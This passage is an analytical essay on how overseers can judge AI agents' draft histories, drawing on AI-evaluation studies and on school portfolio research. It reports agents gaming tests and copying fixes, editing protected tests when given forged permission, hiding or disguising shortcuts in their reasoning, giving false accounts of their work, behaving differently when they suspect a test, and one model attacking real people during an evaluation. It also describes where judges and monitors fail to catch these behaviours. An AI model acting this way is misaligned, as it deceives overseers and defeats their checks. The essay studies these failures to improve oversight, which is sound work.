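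The judge instructed to check each step also failed in the opposite way, mostly overlooking false statements in the final reply. In 50 runs, the agent added an invented promise. The judge caught all eight promises with one particular wording, but only one of the other 42. In another run, the reply said that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge approved it after going through all six steps. A separate check of the reply might have caught this, but Mohammadi didn't test one. The judge was also a 14-billion-parameter model that is weak by current standards.

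Scoring a draft and its history in separate calls to the same model may help, even if nothing is hidden from the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that when an AI judge scored several qualities of an essay in one call, a common impression influenced all the scores. Scoring each quality in its own call halved this effect. The finding was exploratory and limited to essays, so it only modestly supports scoring a draft separately from its history. Some evaluators already do this. For example, *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, hides the agent's steps from the judge of its answers and measures the process separately.

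The judge of the revision history needs a complete record, and it is easy to omit parts by mistake. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, compared verdicts on single steps when the judge's record stopped at that step and when it continued to the end of the run. At first, the software that prepared the records dropped every tool call, which left most of the steps blank. Claude Opus 5 then flagged two of 30 wrong steps with the shorter record and 17 with the longer one. With the calls restored, it flagged 20 and 22, so seeing the rest of the run helped much less than the first results suggested.

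Seeing intermediate work can also make a judge's score of the final result more accurate. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that, on coding tasks, a judge that inspected intermediate work differed from the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a judge that saw only final outputs. The first judge was also an agent that could use tools, so access to intermediate work may not explain the whole difference. Still, when two such judges disagree, evaluators shouldn't automatically prefer the score based only on the final output.

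Averaging the two scores would hide the most useful cases. Suppose Run C gets 10 for its code and 2 for its process because it copied the official fix, while a mediocre run that copied nothing gets 6 for both. Both average 6, although only Run C needs an investigation.

Edinburgh's medical school used much of this procedure for its student projects. Supervisors gave separate grades for the student's conduct of the project and for the report, and a second marker graded the report without knowing who the student was. If the two report grades differed by more than a full letter, or if either was a fail, at least one more examiner graded the report without seeing the earlier marks. This happened to 98 of the 399 projects, so an overseer who copies the scheme should expect to need extra examiners often.

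A third opinion may not settle much if it is only another overall grade. In McKinstry and colleagues' data, the extra examiners' marks correlated at only 0.11 with the second markers', though the extra examiners mostly saw disputed or weak reports, where agreement is harder. When the work is an agent's, the third reader can often check a specific claim instead. For example, if the history judge's finding is that Run C copied its fix, the reader can open the log at that command and compare the two pieces of code.

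## Telling deception from honest error

A log can prove that an agent copied a fix or left a fault in place, but it rarely shows why. Suppose the agent in Run B has added its special case for "7 March 2026", and a reviewer replies that the parser still fails on other single-digit days. In draft 3 the agent rewrites the special case, leaves the rest of the parser as it was, and reports that it has dealt with the comment. The report is false, and the fault has survived a revision. At least four explanations fit:

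- **Inability.** The agent tried to write a general pattern, couldn't, and wrongly believed that its last edit had worked.
- **Misreading.** The agent took the comment as a complaint about how it had written the special case.
- **Permitted shortcut.** The agent thinks the user only needs the visible test to pass.
- **Concealment.** The agent knows the parser is broken and says otherwise so that the overseer will accept the work.

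Only concealment is deception, because only there does the overseer's false belief serve the agent's aim.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different behaviour when the overseer changes the conditions. In the table, "hidden test" means the agent learns that a test it can't see will replace the visible one.

| Explanation | More specific feedback | Direct question about the fault | Hidden test | Repeated runs from the same point |
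|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Fault stays unless the feedback gives the answer away | Agent admits the fault or can't find it | Agent still fails | Fault stays in nearly every run |
| Misreading | Fault goes | Agent describes a different problem | Agent still fails | Some runs read the feedback correctly |
| Permitted shortcut | Fault goes once the feedback rules the shortcut out | Agent describes the shortcut openly | Agent tries a real repair | Shortcut recurs, usually with an open account of it |
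| Concealment | Named fault goes, but unnamed ones stay | Agent denies the fault or gives a false account | Agent tries a real repair, or hides the fault another way | Fault recurs, often with a false report |

These are tendencies, and more than one explanation can apply to the same case. An agent that can't repair the parser may take a shortcut and then hide it.

One trajectory is rarely enough to distinguish between the explanations, because each predicts how the agent's behavior would change under different conditions, and a trajectory has only one set of conditions. Run B's draft 3 shows what the agent did after one vague comment, but not what it would have done if the reviewer had written "8 March 2026 returns an error". The experiments on revision showed that agents often ignore feedback for innocent reasons, so the fault's survival alone is weak evidence of deception.

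The hidden test can separate inability and misreading from a permitted shortcut and concealment, but it won't reliably separate the last two from each other. That depends mostly on the direct question, which is also the easiest check for a deceptive agent to pass. A better check would vary whether the agent expects concealment to work. In half the runs, the overseer could tell the agent that somebody will try every date in the year before accepting the parser. If false reports mostly disappear in those runs, the chance of going undetected probably contributed to them, which is the kind of evidence Shkolnikov wants. Even that isn't conclusive, since the warning might simply prompt the agent to check its work.

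### Changing one thing at a time

Controlled variation can expose a shortcut that the reasoning text doesn't mention. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on maths problems whose question numbers were secretly the correct answers, and compared it with one trained without this leak.

| Number shown with the question | Model trained with the leak | Model trained without it |
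|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 75.2% correct | 27.6% correct |
| None | 19.6% correct | 27.6% correct |
| Wrong answer | 1.3% correct | 27.1% correct |

The first model was plainly copying the leaked answer, but its written reasoning often looked like honest work, and sometimes like honest revision. In one problem about triangles in a cube, the model counted −20 of a certain kind, wrote that this was clearly incorrect, "re-evaluated" and arrived at the leaked answer, 24. When the researchers cut the reasoning off early and forced an answer, the model already gave 24. An overseer who read only the finished reasoning would have thought the model had caught its own mistake.

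Wang and colleagues turned this early answering into a detector that flags a response when the model can earn the reward after writing very little of its reasoning. The detector beat a monitor that read the whole reasoning text, by a wide margin in most settings. But a flag shows only that the model could earn the reward with little reasoning, which it could do without trying to mislead the reader. The method also requires cutting the model's reasoning short, and an overseer needs unusual access to do that.

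Zhang's experiment with protected tests kept the task impossible and varied the social context instead. The agent was told that a peer had edited the test, that somebody had authorised the edit, or neither. With a full set of editing tools and strict instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol never edited the test in 18 runs without the forged authorisation. With it, the model considered the edit in five of seven runs and made it in two. This pattern fits an agent that takes a shortcut when it believes it has permission. But the samples are small, and Zhang separates behaviour from intent, since reasoning text can show that a model considered an action without establishing that the model was sincere.

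### Restarting a run from a chosen action

Gerson and Aditya developed a method they call action branches, which measures how much each action in a run affects the ending. An action here is a tool call with its result, or a reply to the user. The experimenter restarts the run many times from just after the action, then many times from just before it, and compares the outcomes:

Effect of *A*ᵢ = E[*m* | *x*, *A*₀, …, *A*ᵢ] − E[*m* | *x*, *A*₀, …, *A*ᵢ₋₁]

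Here *x* is the prompt, *A*₀ to *A*ᵢ are the actions so far, *m* is the outcome of interest, and E is the average of *m* over the restarted runs. The method needs no access to the model's activations, so it works on commercial models.

Gerson and Aditya used it on tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, which the agent had to win against a very strong opponent. The agent earned 10 points for a win and lost one point for a loss. It could buy hints at a set price or tamper with the game. Before the official game, it had to read the game's code and play a practice match, so that differences in cheating wouldn't merely reflect which agents had noticed the loophole or realised how hard the game was. The outcome *m* was the number of runs in which the agent bought a hint, divided by the number in which it bought a hint or tampered with the game.

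OpenAI's o3 often tried to read the opponent's source code early in a run. The experimenters had compiled that code, so the attempt produced only an error message. It still made o3 more likely to cheat, an effect GPT-5 did not show. In a run where o3 instead went straight to the practice match, the share of hints rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over those actions. The failed attempt gave o3 no information about the opponent, so it doesn't fit well with the usual explanation that an agent cheats because it has found a way to.

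Gerson and Aditya call this moderate evidence, which seems right because they branched only four of o3's runs and restarted 20 times at each point. With 20 restarts, a true rate of 50% can easily come out as low as 30% or as high as 70%. They also say they proved nothing about the models' motives.

How the models responded to the point penalty for hints is somewhat better evidence of whether they chose to cheat. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all cheated more as the penalty rose, and they almost never took a hint when the penalty was 11 points, which would have left them no better off winning than losing. A confused model would be unlikely to respond so consistently to the penalty. But the published prompt didn't forbid tampering, so these models may have considered it allowed.

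For the date parser, an overseer could restart Run C just before and just after the agent searches the project's history. If 18 of 20 runs copy the official fix when restarted after the search, but only 6 of 20 do when restarted before it, the search raised the rate of copying by 60 percentage points. The overseer still wouldn't know whether the agent searched in order to copy or searched for background and decided to copy only after finding the fix.

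Failure can also push an agent towards a shortcut. Gerson and Aditya found that models cheated more after trying and failing, and that just telling them the task was hard didn't always have the same effect. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, where they gave agents a teammate's code that contained shortcuts. Given three such examples, GPT-5.5 used a shortcut in 0.8% of its first submissions. It went on to use one while responding to error reports in 14.5% of the tasks where its first submission failed, although this figure varied a lot between repetitions. A shortcut that first appears in draft 3 may therefore be a response to an honest failure in draft 1.

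### How agents describe their own shortcuts

An agent that writes openly about a shortcut is not hiding it. In *BAITBENCH*, two judge models agreed that 681 runs contained reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues then had a third model classify what the agents in those runs had written about their work.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy | 291 | 42.7% |
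| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only general worries, such as overfitting | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

The first two rows together make up 59.3% of the runs, but that total probably overstates how often agents knowingly cheated. The 42.7% who presented the shortcut as a success seem to have thought it was allowed. The basic instructions asked for the lowest possible error and banned using the test answers, but they didn't ban looking up near-copies in the training data, which many of the agents did.

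Half the runs had an extra rule that excluded such methods and told the agent to report any it suspected. Prasad and colleagues matched runs with and without this rule, and found 238 pairs in which the agent took a shortcut both times and its writing could be compared. With the rule, the share of runs in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share in which it questioned the shortcut's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. So in roughly 63 of these runs, the agent had a rule against the method, recognised the problem in writing, and submitted the work anyway. An overseer needs a category for agents that break a rule openly, separate from those for permitted shortcuts and concealment.

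Hu and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which the code contained a shortcut that the reasoning text didn't mention. They trained four small open models on programming problems with tests the models could trick, for example by ending the test program early with a success signal. A run counted as a shortcut only if the code contained a known trick, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the trick, omitted it or presented it as legitimate.

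Two Qwen models omitted or disguised about 30% of their shortcuts in their reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B did so with nearly all of theirs. Omission was far more common than disguise. A person who checked 150 of the Qwen cases put the rate at 24%, so the judge probably flagged slightly too many. The training reward depended on whether the reasoning was present in the right format, but not on its content.

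An omission is weak evidence of concealment, especially because the prompt called for brief reasoning. Newer models can also do more work without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about six minutes.

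A false justification is harder to excuse. In another part of their study, Hu and colleagues described the shortcuts to the models in the prompt and varied only the wording about using them. When the prompt encouraged shortcuts, one Qwen model acknowledged 98.7% of them in its reasoning. When the prompt stated that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them, the model still took shortcuts but acknowledged 1.7% of them and presented 61.2% as legitimate. Gemma acknowledged about 90% under the same prompt, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Each version had also been trained under its own prompt, so the difference includes the effect of training.

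### Asking the agent directly

An overseer who suspects a fault can ask the model about it. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* retells a case from the researcher Greenblatt, who had a model build a set of questions. Each question contained its own answer, which made the set useless. When Greenblatt asked for samples, the model displayed them without comment. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it named the flaw at once.

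The model's quick answer proves only that it could find the flaw when asked to look. The article may be right that the model could see the problem all along, but to distinguish oversight from concealment, somebody would have to ask at several points in the run, or show the same samples to a fresh copy of the model with no stake in the work.

The wording of the question matters too. Hu and colleagues asked the Qwen model that disguised its shortcuts whether ending the tests early was a reward hack. It answered correctly when the question was about somebody's code, but when the question was about code it was considering itself, it was more likely to describe this as a way of *preventing* reward hacking. The model could evidently still recognize the hack, so an overseer should ask the agent to account for itself and also ask about the code without mentioning whose it is.

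Some researchers ask the model a follow-up question but read the answer from its activations instead of its reply. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks the question in its title, then classifies the activations at the point where the model answers yes or no. Its median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. The researchers set the detector to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If it also flagged 1% of the honest statements in the test, 0.82 would mean catching about 65% of the lies. Asking instead whether the answer was honest or truthful gave 0.79.

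Adding a follow-up question doesn't always help. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a follow-up exchange greatly improved detection for Llama on one set of statements but made no difference on another. For Qwen, it made detection somewhat worse. *Telling FIBS* (2026) offers more varied follow-up questions, of thirteen kinds, including requests for sources, consistency checks and questions about specific details.

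All three experiments test whether a detector can recognise deception from answers, not from successive drafts. Their methods might work for drafts too, for instance if an evaluator asked the agent after each revision whether it had dealt with every comment. But a detector trained on false answers could easily miss a draft that misleads by leaving something out.

### Changing an answer is not an admission

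When an overseer challenges an agent, the agent may also confess to something it didn't do. In Bui's code reviews, agents sometimes broke correct work after mistaken criticism, so a sudden change after a challenge doesn't prove that the agent knew its first answer was wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) looked at correct answers that the models had given at least 90% confidence. After a challenge, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of these answers and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%.

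Whether a challenge improves the answers overall depends on how good they were to begin with. If *a* is the share of first answers that are correct, *k* the share of correct answers the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

and the challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For OLMo-2 7B on one set of science questions, that break-even point was 74.2%. Its first answers were 76.6% correct, so challenging it probably did slightly more harm than good, although the interval for the change includes zero.

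Other small models do much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% of cases when its correct answer was challenged, but corrected a wrong answer in only 12.5% of cases. At those rates, if it answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and someone challenged all 100 answers, it would abandon about 33 correct answers and fix two or three wrong ones. An overseer who read those changes as admissions would almost always be mistaken.

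Larger models resist pushback better. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters abandoned correct answers at about the same rate as they corrected wrong ones. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the first rate was 0.7 times the second. The paper describes this as pushback no longer being net-destructive. But by the formula above, equal rates give a break-even point of 50%, and a ratio of 0.7 gives about 59%. A model that is right more often than its break-even point will still lose more correct answers than it gains.

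*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) warns against measuring sycophancy in frontier models with a single number. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 conversation replays across eleven models, comparing each replay that contained a challenge with one that left it out. A count of changed answers would not distinguish how two of the models behaved on questions with a true answer. One reworked the problem and corrected itself, while the other abandoned correct answers without writing out any work.

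How to interpret a revision also depends on what the critic said. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer when the user offers no new information from correcting a wrong one when the user supplies evidence. A rewrite is sensible if the reviewer of the date parser includes a failing date. If the reviewer only asks "are you sure?", the overseer should test both drafts before concluding anything from the change.

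### Agents that suspect a test

All these checks are harder to interpret if the agent behaves differently when it thinks somebody is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether somebody is monitoring them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which evidence from the model's activations linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

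One small experiment suggests that an agent can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a planted shortcut and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the drop makes it unlikely that Fable 5.2 took most of the shortcuts because it couldn't do otherwise. It doesn't establish concealment, because the model may have read the added line as a sign that shortcuts were unwelcome.

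The same post contains better evidence of misreporting. When Fable 5.2 described its solutions, it gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the code did something materially different from what it described. peralice at first took the graders' flags for false alarms because the model's account sounded honest. Comparing the account with the code confirmed that the numbers differed, but didn't explain why.

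An agent that suspects it is being tested can also come to think a harmful action is allowed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI security evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems wise, because otherwise any agent could excuse a harmful action by writing that it was in a simulation.

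Restarting a run has an advantage over building a special test because, up to the restart, the agent sees exactly what it saw during the original work and has no new reason to be suspicious. The overseer can then change one ordinary detail, such as how precisely the reviewer describes the failing date. An unusual message, such as a sudden question about lying, is much more likely to make the agent suspect a test.

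## What school portfolios showed about reliability and validity

Researchers who studied school portfolios examined the reliability and validity of the grading. Grading is reliable to the extent that independent scorings of the same work agree, and valid to the extent that the scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Judgments of an agent's drafts could lack either quality.

In portfolio assessment, students collect work over several months, and raters score the collection using a rubric that describes the work that should earn each score. Some portfolios contain only finished pieces, while others include drafts and the students' reflections on them. ASCD's *Synthesis of Research / Portfolio Research* (1994), a review for educators, describes how students in Pittsburgh chose at least six pieces under headings such as "a satisfying piece" and "an unsatisfying piece". The students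 also commented on their choices and how they had worked.

Reformers wanted portfolios because they distrusted timed tests. Gearhart, Herman and colleagues write in *Writing Portfolios at the Elementary Level* that a typical writing test gave students 20 to 50 minutes on a set topic, with no provision for planning or revising. Reformers also expected the form of a test to influence teaching, a belief Stecher sums up as "what you test is what you get". By this reasoning, a test made of long, revised work should encourage teachers to assign more of it. Some of the people who developed portfolios never meant them for public accountability. Pittsburgh's portfolios grew out of a project called Arts Propel. Drew Gitomer, who worked on it, says in Education Next's *Portfolio Assessment* that such efforts focused on teachers and classrooms.

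Enthusiasm for portfolio assessment far exceeded the evidence for it. ASCD's reviewers found 89 publications on the subject, but only seven reported technical data or used accepted research methods.

### How closely raters agreed

Vermont was the first state to build its assessment programme around portfolios. In 1991–92, the first full year, fourth and eighth graders compiled them in writing and maths. Teachers scored their own students' writing on a four-point scale for each of five criteria, such as organisation and voice. A second rater rescored a sample. In *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?* (1993), Koretz, Stecher and colleagues found that the correlation between the two raters' scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 on single criteria. (A correlation of 1 means the raters rank the work identically, and 0 means their scores are unrelated.) Adding up all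 the scores for a portfolio raised the average correlation only to between 0.49 and 0.60.

The state withheld many of the results it had planned to publish. Even some statewide figures were misleading, because random errors spread scores out. On one maths criterion, raters gave 17% of fourth graders a 2 out of 4, but Koretz and colleagues estimated the true figure at about 8%.

The share of identical scores can also make raters look more reliable than they are. *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues, 1993) describes a maths criterion on which two raters gave the same score to 89% of eighth-grade portfolios, yet their scores correlated at only 0.35. Nearly every portfolio got the lowest score, so pairing the scores at random would have produced 85% agreement. The same problem affects monitors that look for rare shortcuts.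 Two monitors that each flag 2% of runs at random will agree on about 96% of runs.

Pittsburgh's raters agreed much more closely, although their job seems to have been harder. They read drafts and reflections as well as finished writing, could use any evidence in the portfolio, and scored the student's accomplishment, use of writing processes and development as a writer. ASCD reports correlations of 0.60 to 0.70 between raters, and a reliability of about 0.80 for scores based on two raters.

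In Pittsburgh, a third person read any portfolio on which two raters differed by more than one point on a six-point scale. Education Week's *Auditors Help Pittsburgh Make Sure Its Portfolio Assessment Measures Up* (1992) reports that this happened to 8.7% of 1,700 portfolios. Many of these disputes were about whether students who had given no evidence of their writing strategies should get low scores. An overseer of agents needs to decide in advance whether missing evidence should lower a score. Run A repairs the date parser on its second draft, so its history contains little evidence of careful revision, but it would be odd to mark the agent down for that.

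Gearhart and colleagues reported even closer agreement in their study of one elementary school. Three experienced raters gave each portfolio a single overall score, and ASCD puts the average correlation between pairs of raters at 0.82. But the researchers had removed the early drafts, notes and self-assessments, so the raters saw only final drafts.

| Programme | What the raters read | Who scored it | Correlation between raters |
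|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont, 1991–92 | Selected pieces in writing and maths | Classroom teachers and volunteers | 0.28–0.60, depending on how researchers combined the scores |
| Pittsburgh | Writing with drafts and reflections | District raters with shared standards | 0.60–0.70 |
| One elementary school | Final drafts of writing | Three experienced raters from another district | 0.82 on average |

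These programmes differed in too many ways to show whether reading drafts makes raters agree more or less. But Pittsburgh's results show that raters can agree fairly well even when they read drafts and the portfolios' contents vary a lot.

Gitomer, who advised Pittsburgh, told Education Week (1995) that the city's raters had spent much more time looking at children's writing and agreeing on what made it good. LeMahieu, Gitomer and Eresh (1995) give the same explanation in *Portfolios Beyond the Classroom*. They had helped to run the programme, so they weren't neutral, but Koretz and colleagues also suspected that having a small group of raters with long experience of it helped.

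Vermont's second year partly supports this explanation. The state moved all the scoring to one site, where raters scored sample work twice a day and discussed their disagreements. *Interim Report* (Koretz, Klein and colleagues, 1993) found that the correlation between raters' total maths scores rose from 0.60 to 0.72 in fourth grade and from 0.53 to 0.79 in eighth grade. In writing it rose much less, from 0.49 to 0.56 in fourth grade and from 0.60 to 0.63 in eighth grade. Discussing examples can evidently help, but an overseer should measure agreement afterwards instead of assuming it worked.

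### What a second rater adds

Averaging several raters' scores makes the result more reliable because some of their errors cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the improvement:

ρₙ = *n*ρ / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the reliability of one rater's score and ρₙ is the reliability of the average of *n* raters' scores. If one rater's score has a reliability of 0.65, two raters give

ρ₂ = (2 × 0.65) / (1 + 0.65) = 1.30 / 1.65 ≈ 0.79

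A third rater raises this to 0.85, and it takes five to reach 0.90.

*Issues in Portfolio Assessment* (Novak, Herman and Gearhart, 1996) estimated reliability from 52 collections of children's stories. With a new rubric, the estimates were 0.65 for one rater and 0.79 for two. With an older rubric, they were 0.57 and 0.73.

These estimates describe how consistently raters *rank* the work. If there is a fixed pass mark, differences in how strict raters are also matter. Accounting for these differences lowered the new rubric's figures to 0.60 for one rater and 0.75 for two. An overseer who accepts every run above a fixed score should use estimates that account for strictness.

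The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors, which is doubtful for AI judges. Two copies of a model may accept the same confident but false explanation of a draft. Their scores will then agree, and averaging them won't remove the mistake. Using different models or adding a person should help, as long as they don't make the same errors.

### Whether the scores measured writing

To check the validity of Vermont's writing scores, Koretz and colleagues compared them with two other tests, an essay on a set topic and a multiple-choice maths test. A writing portfolio should agree more closely with the essay than with the maths test. Because unreliable scoring weakens correlations, they corrected for it. The usual correction is

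corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

For example, an observed correlation of 0.30 between scores with reliabilities of 0.43 and 0.67, roughly the values for eighth-grade writing, becomes 0.56. The corrected results were:

| Portfolio score | Correlation with the essay | Correlation with the maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, best piece | 0.47 | 0.50 |
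| Grade 4, other pieces | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Grade 8, best piece | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Grade 8, other pieces | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Portfolio scores correlated reasonably well with essay scores, but about as well with maths scores. In fourth grade, a student's maths score predicted the portfolio score as well as the essay did. The portfolio scores may partly have reflected something that helps in both subjects, such as general academic ability or support at home, rather than skill specific to writing.

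This evidence isn't conclusive, because the writing test was a single essay, which would tend to lower its correlation with the portfolios, and the correction is uncertain when scoring is this unreliable. But the maths portfolios had a similar problem. They correlated about as strongly with the organisation and grammar of the essay (between 0.33 and 0.38) as with the maths test (a corrected 0.35 in fourth grade and 0.31 in eighth grade).

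An overseer could run the same check on a judge of revision histories. If the judge's suspicion scores correlate as strongly with the length of the record or the quality of the agent's prose as with confirmed shortcuts, the judge is probably responding to the wrong things.

At the elementary school Gearhart and colleagues studied, raters agreed closely on portfolio scores, but those scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with overall scores on a standard writing test. ASCD reports that two-thirds of the students who counted as "masters" by portfolio would not have done so by the test. Those two-thirds were four of six third graders, and the correlation comes from only 16 children, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The study shows that raters can agree closely on scores whose validity is in doubt, but it is too small to give a good estimate of how often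 portfolio scores are misleading.

A child's writing could also count as adequate or inadequate depending on the scoring method. Ten third graders had adequate portfolios when raters scored each collection as a whole, but five of them fell short when the researchers averaged the scores of separate pieces. Gearhart and colleagues suspect that raters paid more attention to the better pieces in a collection. A judge who gives one score to a long agent history could similarly overlook a single bad step among many good ones.

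Defenders of portfolios can reply that the timed test was the worse measure. Writers outside school usually have time to plan, ask for comments and revise, so a student who writes badly in a short test may still be a capable writer. They also argue that students do better on work with a real purpose, and that help with planning and revising is part of good teaching. ASCD considers it impossible to tell from these studies which assessment was more accurate.

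That reply is reasonable if the aim is to judge what students can do with support, but much weaker if it is to judge what they can do alone, because a portfolio may contain other people's ideas and corrections.

### Whose work is it?

Gearhart, Herman and colleagues (1993), in *Whose work is it?*, studied how much help students received with the work that goes into portfolios. Nine teachers, from first to sixth grade, each chose two strong, two average and two weak writers. The teachers rated the help they gave these 54 students on 228 assignments, from 0 (none) to 3. For content and organisation, a 3 meant the student had received detailed guidelines, such as an outline of the sections to write and their order.

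| Kind of help | Strong writers: rated 2 or 3 | Weak writers: rated 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Content and organisation | 34% | 72% |
| Style | 13% | 55% |
| Spelling, grammar and punctuation | 26% | 60% |

If the help worked, it would make weak writers' portfolios look more like strong writers' portfolios. The amount of help also varied between classrooms. For help with content and organisation, one fourth-grade teacher's ratings averaged 0.50 for strong writers and 2.17 for weak ones, while a first-grade teacher's were high for both groups, at 2.83 and 2.88. A rater who compared portfolios from these two classes would be comparing the teachers as well as the students.

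The study covered only nine teachers, who reported on themselves, and giving a child an outline is not the same as writing the essay. But Gearhart and colleagues sensibly distinguish between a classroom teacher, who knows how a student produced a piece and can allow for the help, and a distant rater, who can't. They suggest adjusting scores for differences in help and in the difficulty of assignments, though they doubt this is feasible.

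An overseer of agents is often in the same position as the distant rater, since feedback that reveals the grading criteria can account for much of an agent's improvement. But the overseer can run the agent again without the help, whereas a student can't forget help already received. If the agent will always work with a reviewer who gives the same sort of comments as the one in the test, the overseer doesn't need to discount the help.

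### Comparing portfolios with days of observation

Few studies have compared portfolios with extended observation of the person's work. *Interrogating the Generalizability of Portfolio Assessments of Beginning Teachers*, by Moss, Sutherland and colleagues (2004), did this with teachers in their first few years on the job. Their portfolios contained lesson plans, videos of lessons, students' work and the teachers' reflections. Researchers watched 16 teachers teach for three to five days each and interviewed them. Another 13 made a second portfolio with a different class or unit.

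In most cases, the second source of evidence added detail but didn't overturn the conclusion drawn from the portfolio. This is encouraging, particularly since the researchers were looking for differences. But the teachers were volunteers, and Moss and colleagues warn against using their sample to estimate how often portfolios mislead.

The exceptions are more useful to someone overseeing agents. One teacher's portfolio included a video of two students discussing each other's essays, and the researchers thought it was among the better student conferences they had seen. She later told them that the peer editing was "phony for me because I don't do that yet", and that she had included it because the portfolio instructions asked for it.

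Another teacher's portfolio made him look worse than he was. He had chosen a class he was struggling with and filled his reflections with criticism of his own teaching. The observer saw a fairly successful teacher whose students could handle most of the work. An overseer who reads an agent's reasoning text could make the same mistake by marking down an agent that discusses its errors and trusting one that doesn't mention them.

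Teachers also worked differently in different settings. One maths teacher had students collect data and give presentations in a statistics unit, but taught algebra by demonstrating procedures and setting repetitive exercises. Either the statistics or the algebra portfolio alone would have given a misleading picture of how he taught.

Moss and colleagues conclude that portfolios of this kind don't show what is typical. A passing portfolio shows that the teacher and a group of students managed a certain kind of practice at least once. Similarly, one good revision trajectory shows only that an agent revised well at least once. To find out how the agent usually behaves, an overseer would need a random sample of its runs, including ordinary work that nobody had set up as a test.

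### Which lessons apply to agents

Overseers of AI agents can avoid some of Vermont's problems. Vermont's students did different tasks under different rules about revision and help, and Koretz and colleagues thought this might be one reason raters disagreed. Uniform rules would have made scores easier to compare, but they might have made the teaching worse, since weaker students may need more help. An overseer who is only testing agents doesn't face this conflict and can give every agent the same task, tools and feedback. This advantage mostly disappears once the agents are doing real work for different users.

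Comparing drafts should also be easier with agents than with students. Gearhart and colleagues asked raters to score each student's progress across the portfolio on a scale from −2 to 3, but the raters felt unable to score most portfolios because the assignments were too different. It is hard to tell whether a writer has improved by comparing a folk tale from October with a report on whales from March. An agent's successive drafts have the same goal, so a judge can check whether a fault in one draft is still there in the next.

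The correlations from school programmes are a poor guide to how closely judges will agree on whether an agent took a shortcut, because portfolio raters were scoring the quality of writing, on which reasonable people can differ. Judges can check the log to see whether Run C opened the official fix. The school results are a better guide to vaguer judgments, such as whether an agent responded thoughtfully to feedback. For those, an overseer should expect to spend time agreeing on standards and examples before the scores are useful.

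The most important difference may be what the people involved had to gain. In 1995, Education Week described the stakes of portfolio scores in Vermont and Pittsburgh as low. Vermont's teachers gave their own students' best pieces in fourth-grade writing the same average score as outside raters did, 2.8 out of 4, but they had little reason to inflate it. Kentucky's programme, by contrast, had trouble with inflated scores and fabricated drafts. An agent whose training rewards a convincing revision history has much more to gain from a high score than Vermont's teachers did, so their restraint is poor evidence of how it would behave.

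## How portfolios and draft histories have been gamed

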